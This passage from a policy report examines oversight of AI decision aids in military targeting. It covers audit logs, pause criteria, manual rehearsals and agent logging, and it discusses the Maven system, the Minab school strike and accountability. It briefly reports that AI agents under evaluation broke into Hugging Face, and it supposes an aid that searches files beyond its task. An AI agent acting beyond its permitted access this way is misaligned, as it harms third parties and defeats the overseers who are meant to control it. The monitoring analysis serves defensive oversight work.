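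| Output | The full recommendation, plus the candidates ranked just below it | What the reviewer saw and what the aid left out |
| Stated reasoning | Any explanation the model wrote | What may have persuaded the reviewer |
| Reviewer | Name, role and hours on shift | Whether she was qualified and rested |
| Time spent | Start, finish and the evidence she opened | Whether her check could have found the error |
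| Decision | Approval, refusal or change, with a short reason | Who relied on the output, and why |
| Result | What the strike hit, whom it harmed and how anyone knows | Whether the recommendation was right |

The log needs a copy of the data, rather than a link to it, because the data may change later. If a faulty database entry leads to a mistaken strike, somebody will probably correct the entry, and an investigator who follows the link a month later will find nothing wrong. The date when somebody last verified the entry matters too. Unless the software displays that date, a building that an analyst classified as a barracks ten years ago looks the same on screen as one checked last week.

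The time a file is open can overstate how long a reviewer studied it, for example if she took a phone call, so the log should also list the images and reports she opened. Commanders shouldn't rank reviewers by these times, because reviewers will learn to leave files open.

At 1,000 recommendations a day, spending 30 seconds typing a log entry for each would take more than eight hours, so software should fill in everything except the reason for the decision and the result. The result is the hardest to obtain because news of civilian deaths may arrive weeks later and usually comes from people outside the force. The log should also include refused recommendations, because they are the near misses that the proposed incident repository would collect.

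Somebody outside the unit should hold the log, and nobody should be able to edit old entries. The log also has to be kept for years. In 2026, journalists were still asking the US military about a strike from February 2024.

### Signs that should trigger a pause

Before a decision aid enters service, a force should set the criteria for pausing its use, because an operations officer with a full target list can easily find a reason to keep using it.

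A rising acceptance rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking. If they accepted 85 per cent of 360 recommendations a day when the aid was new, chance alone would produce a rate of 91 per cent or more on less than one day in 1,000. A rise of half a percentage point a week is harder to spot, because no single day looks odd and each week differs little from the one before. Comparing each week with the original 85 per cent works better. By the fourth week the rate is 87 per cent over 2,520 recommendations, which chance would produce in less than one week in 300.

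Reviewers may accept more recommendations because the aid has improved or because they are checking less carefully. Auditors can distinguish the two by planting bad recommendations in the queue, provided the software makes it impossible for a planted entry to reach a strike planner. If reviewers normally catch 16 out of 20 planted errors a week, they would catch 11 or fewer by chance in about one week in 100.

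Falling review times are another sign, but the median may stay at ten minutes while a quarter of the reviews drop below one minute. Counting the reviews that were too short for anyone to open a second source is a better measure.

The types of error can change while the total stays the same. If reviewers used to find ten misidentified vehicles a week and now find ten outdated addresses, a data feed has probably stopped updating, and every recommendation that relied on that feed needs to be reviewed again.

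The force should stop using the aid immediately if the model changes without notice, since it has approved only the old version. Software can check the version number each morning and rerun a fixed set of cases, which may also reveal a change to the hidden instructions. A single action outside the assigned task, such as a vehicle-ranking aid searching personnel files, also justifies switching the aid off without statistical evidence.

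A narrower response to the statistical signs may be enough, such as pausing recommendations about people while auditors examine a sample. If each of three such signs gives a false alarm in one week in 100, the force should expect one or two unnecessary pauses a year. Any duty officer should be able to order a pause, but only the commander should be able to end it, after hearing what the technical staff found.

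### Rehearsing work without the aid

A commander will hesitate to pause an aid if her staff can't do the work without it. Suppose her headquarters approves 100 targets a day with the aid, and staff who have never practised can prepare only five by hand. A pause would mean 95 fewer targets a day, and some of those may be guns that are firing at her troops, so she will probably keep a suspect aid running. If monthly rehearsals have kept manual output at 30 a day, and everyone knows that troops under fire come first, she can accept a pause of two days.

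When a platform fuses data, analysts may be able to reach the original images and reports only through that platform. Engineers should therefore make it possible to switch off the rankings while leaving the map and the source files available. They can test this in a rehearsal.

Rehearsals also give the commander an error rate for manual work, which she can compare with the aid's error rate to judge whether a pause is the safer choice. They should include the restart, when staff have to recheck what the aid produced shortly before the pause.

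### Agents that act over many steps

An agent's log has to include every program the agent called, the data it got back and every attempt that access controls blocked. An agent that takes 20 steps on each of 1,000 tasks a day leaves 20,000 entries. Nobody can read them all, so software has to compare each step with a list of permitted actions and send the exceptions to a person, who should also read a few complete runs chosen at random. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and a gap in the log should be a reason to stop the agent.

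Even a leading developer can be slow to learn what its agents have done. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. A headquarters that took a week to discover a fault in a targeting agent might already have acted on its output many times.

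### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (Centcom), which is responsible for the Middle East, ran the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, and relied heavily on the Maven Smart System.

Official statements about Maven mostly concern speed and scale. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, the Pentagon official Stanley (2026) said that the system's users had quadrupled and its daily consumption of AI data had risen eightfold. He credited this growth with cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting in Centcom's region from weeks to hours. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles". Neither man's quoted remarks include an error rate.

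Press reports add detail but rely largely on unnamed officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes software that combines more than 150 data inputs and is used between the initial intelligence and later stages of review. Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and checking them against an operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

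Claude's role inside Maven is less clear. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Straits Times both report that the military used Anthropic's technology in its Iran operations, but neither specifies what the model did for any particular target. This gap is serious because a language model that summarises reports poses different risks from one that ranks buildings. Congress seems to have known little more early in the war, judging by NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, published at the time.

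US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner for rules on autonomous weapons, says the United States and Israel together claimed 4,000 in the first four days. The reported total was 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures count targets struck, and planners may have prepared many of the target files long before the war. The figures don't show how many targets the software suggested or how long anyone spent checking them.

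### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school.

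Counts of the dead from the strike on the Minab school differ. In early March, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, a figure Reuters couldn't confirm (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) gave 165 dead, including 110 schoolgirls. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) cited Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths. In early April, Minab's general prosecutor announced a final toll of 156. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) lists the dead as 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child.

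Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, still put the death toll at 168 in July. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, put it at more than 170. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's figure seems the most useful because it is itemised. He represents a party to the war, but his total is lower than the one Iranian state media kept using.

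Within hours of the strike, some Pentagon staff knew that the United States was responsible. Hegseth later announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Centcom's commander ordered it, which limits its independence. In July, Sputnik relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had for months not started the final phase of its inquiry. Press TV and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describe that phase as an intelligence review.

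By the autumn, officials were saying that the main investigation had been all but complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the findings until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the work was still going on. The Pentagon had apparently not released the findings by early December. The House committee's defence bill would require it to hand over the final report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could put off that deadline indefinitely by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

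The public therefore knows of the findings only through officials who spoke anonymously and said they couldn't share everything. They described a series of smaller failures, beginning with the outdated intelligence. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left little time to finalise targets, and some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

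UN investigators reached a harsher conclusion in September. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

The officials said that staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some Centcom personnel had expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

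Both accounts could be accurate. Software can work exactly as its contract specifies and still contribute to a disaster if its users believe it performs a check that it doesn't. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that might rule the target out, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the check would have caught this error, especially as the analyst's note was in a separate system.

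It remains unknown whether an algorithm gave the school a high priority or displayed one that people had set. There appears to be no public evidence that Claude had any role in the choice. Nothing in the published account points to misalignment either, since a perfectly aligned decision aid could have recommended the school if it had only the old classification. The better-supported explanation is bad data combined with automation bias.

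### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, said that month that Project Maven's computer vision had helped identify the targets. According to Bloomberg (2024), she stressed that the software helped find potential targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI. She also said "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

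Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, died that night in the Iraqi city of al-Qaim. His brother told Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, that a strike had hit a parked car a few metres from him. The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent the family a letter of condolence in January 2025.

When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a Centcom spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

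The two answers are compatible, but only if the first is weak evidence. If nobody recorded which strikes relied on AI, an investigator would find no indication of AI use whether or not the software had been involved. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

Even if Maven were proven to have found the target, that would not prove it caused al-Rawi's death. If he was standing near a lawful target, the mistake may have been in the estimate of who was nearby, which a person or another program could have made. The investigation by Airwars and The Independent reports that the Pentagon admitted one civilian death from that night's strikes, but a separate Airwars assessment says it admitted two without specifying whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria. It is therefore too early to call al-Rawi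 the first civilian whom a military has admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike.

In 2025, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. This could make it easier for investigators to trace which intelligence in a target file was made with AI, provided the label stays attached when staff copy the product into the file.

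### Civilian-harm staff and outside audits

Logs are of little use if nobody investigates reports of harm. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent and respond to civilian casualties, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025, but had not fully met any by the September deadline.

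Some of the problems began before Hegseth took office. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee didn't assign responsibility for the actions until December 2024, the month it last met. In February 2025, officials proposed abolishing or shrinking much of the programme. Staff then left, and the Army stopped paying for a database that, from October 2025, would have standardised reports of civilian harm. By April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary responsible for policy disagreed that he needed a plan to ensure compliance.

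The loss of the database matters for decision aids because the database would have helped to fill in the last row of the log. The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the review appeared, the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The inspector general also questioned whether the Joint Staff had done enough to standardise the words officers use for levels of certainty, a criticism the Joint Staff disputed. Without a standard, a reviewer may not know whether a colleague's "probable" means a higher or lower likelihood than a machine's 85 per cent.

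Critics thought the review was too mild. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called it a "whitewash", and Just Security argues that the report reveals actual violations of law and policy. The Joint Staff, by contrast, objected that Pentagon organisations were still meeting their legal duties.

Bloomberg's sources said that cuts reduced Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that Centcom had asked to keep a staff of 16 and had warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. It adds that the Pentagon may soon revive part of the programme. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian-harm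 work.

The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official who called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. The claim has some basis, since software can search far more records than one person can. But Maven can't independently check targets that staff used it to select, particularly if selection and checking both rely on the same outdated entry. The remaining staff at the protection centre said they weren't allowed to investigate incidents such as Minab.

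Congress has begun to ask how anyone could audit AI-enabled military decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions. If they are right, an auditor needs more than proof that a person approved the decision.

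Two proposals from June would produce some of the evidence needed to investigate harm. The House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026) includes a pilot of technology that verifies which person authorised a consequential action. It would establish who approved a strike, but not whether that person had examined the evidence for it. An amendment by Ansari (2026) would require a report on AI tools' false positives, false negatives and other errors, and on whether any tool had selected targets or authorised attacks without direct human confirmation. The Pentagon could hardly answer these questions without knowing which strikes involved AI.

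### Who can be held responsible

When an error passes from one person to another, each can truthfully point to someone else's part in it. For example, the analyst relied on the database, the commander relied on the analyst, and the supplier delivered what the contract specified.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible because international law makes it liable for what its armed forces do. A government can therefore owe an explanation and compensation no matter which individual was at fault, and it can provide both without waiting for a finding about the software. Al-Rawi's brother said the family had received no payment from the US military, only the letter.

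Criminal guilt is personal and usually requires intent or knowledge, though lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But that rule requires somebody to have committed a crime, and honestly misidentifying a building may not be one. This is why the UN investigators' phrase "beyond negligence" matters. Carelessness alone can be enough for discipline, dismissal or changes to command.

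Under the revised American targeting doctrine, a commander can't shift her responsibility to the software, but it would be unfair to blame her alone for a database error she couldn't have known about. An investigator should ask what each person knew, what they could have changed and what their job required them to check.

An invented example shows why those questions often lead to people higher in the chain of command. Ten entries on a target list are out of date. Four people check the list in turn, and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing any given bad entry. On average, fewer than one bad entry gets past all four. The commander then demands the list in a quarter of the time, and each person's chance of noticing falls to 20 per cent. Now about four bad entries get through. None of the reviewers did anything unusual, but the commander's deadline increased the number of missed errors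 more than sixfold. If the staff had warned her, as Centcom reportedly warned Hegseth about the staffing cuts, she can't easily claim that the result was unforeseeable.

Suppliers are held accountable mainly through their contracts. Palantir's position on Minab is reasonable if its contract made the government responsible for data quality, as two people familiar with the terms told Bloomberg. It would be weaker if Palantir's staff knew that officers expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence and didn't correct them. Several former senior officers work for the company, including some with high-level clearances at Centcom's headquarters, so an investigator should ask what they had heard.

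Political leaders answer to legislatures and voters. Representative Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of which linked Hegseth's cuts to the Minab strike. In November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee, a step that Massie warned would kill them, according to Prothom Alo's *US House blocks bid to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth*. The vote did not establish what caused the strike, and members voted without the Pentagon's public account of it.

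A force can make responsibility clearer before anything goes wrong. It should name the person who keeps each data source current, the person who sets the thresholds and the commander who sets the daily volume. The supplier should also sign a list of the checks its software does not perform, and every operator should read this list before using the aid.
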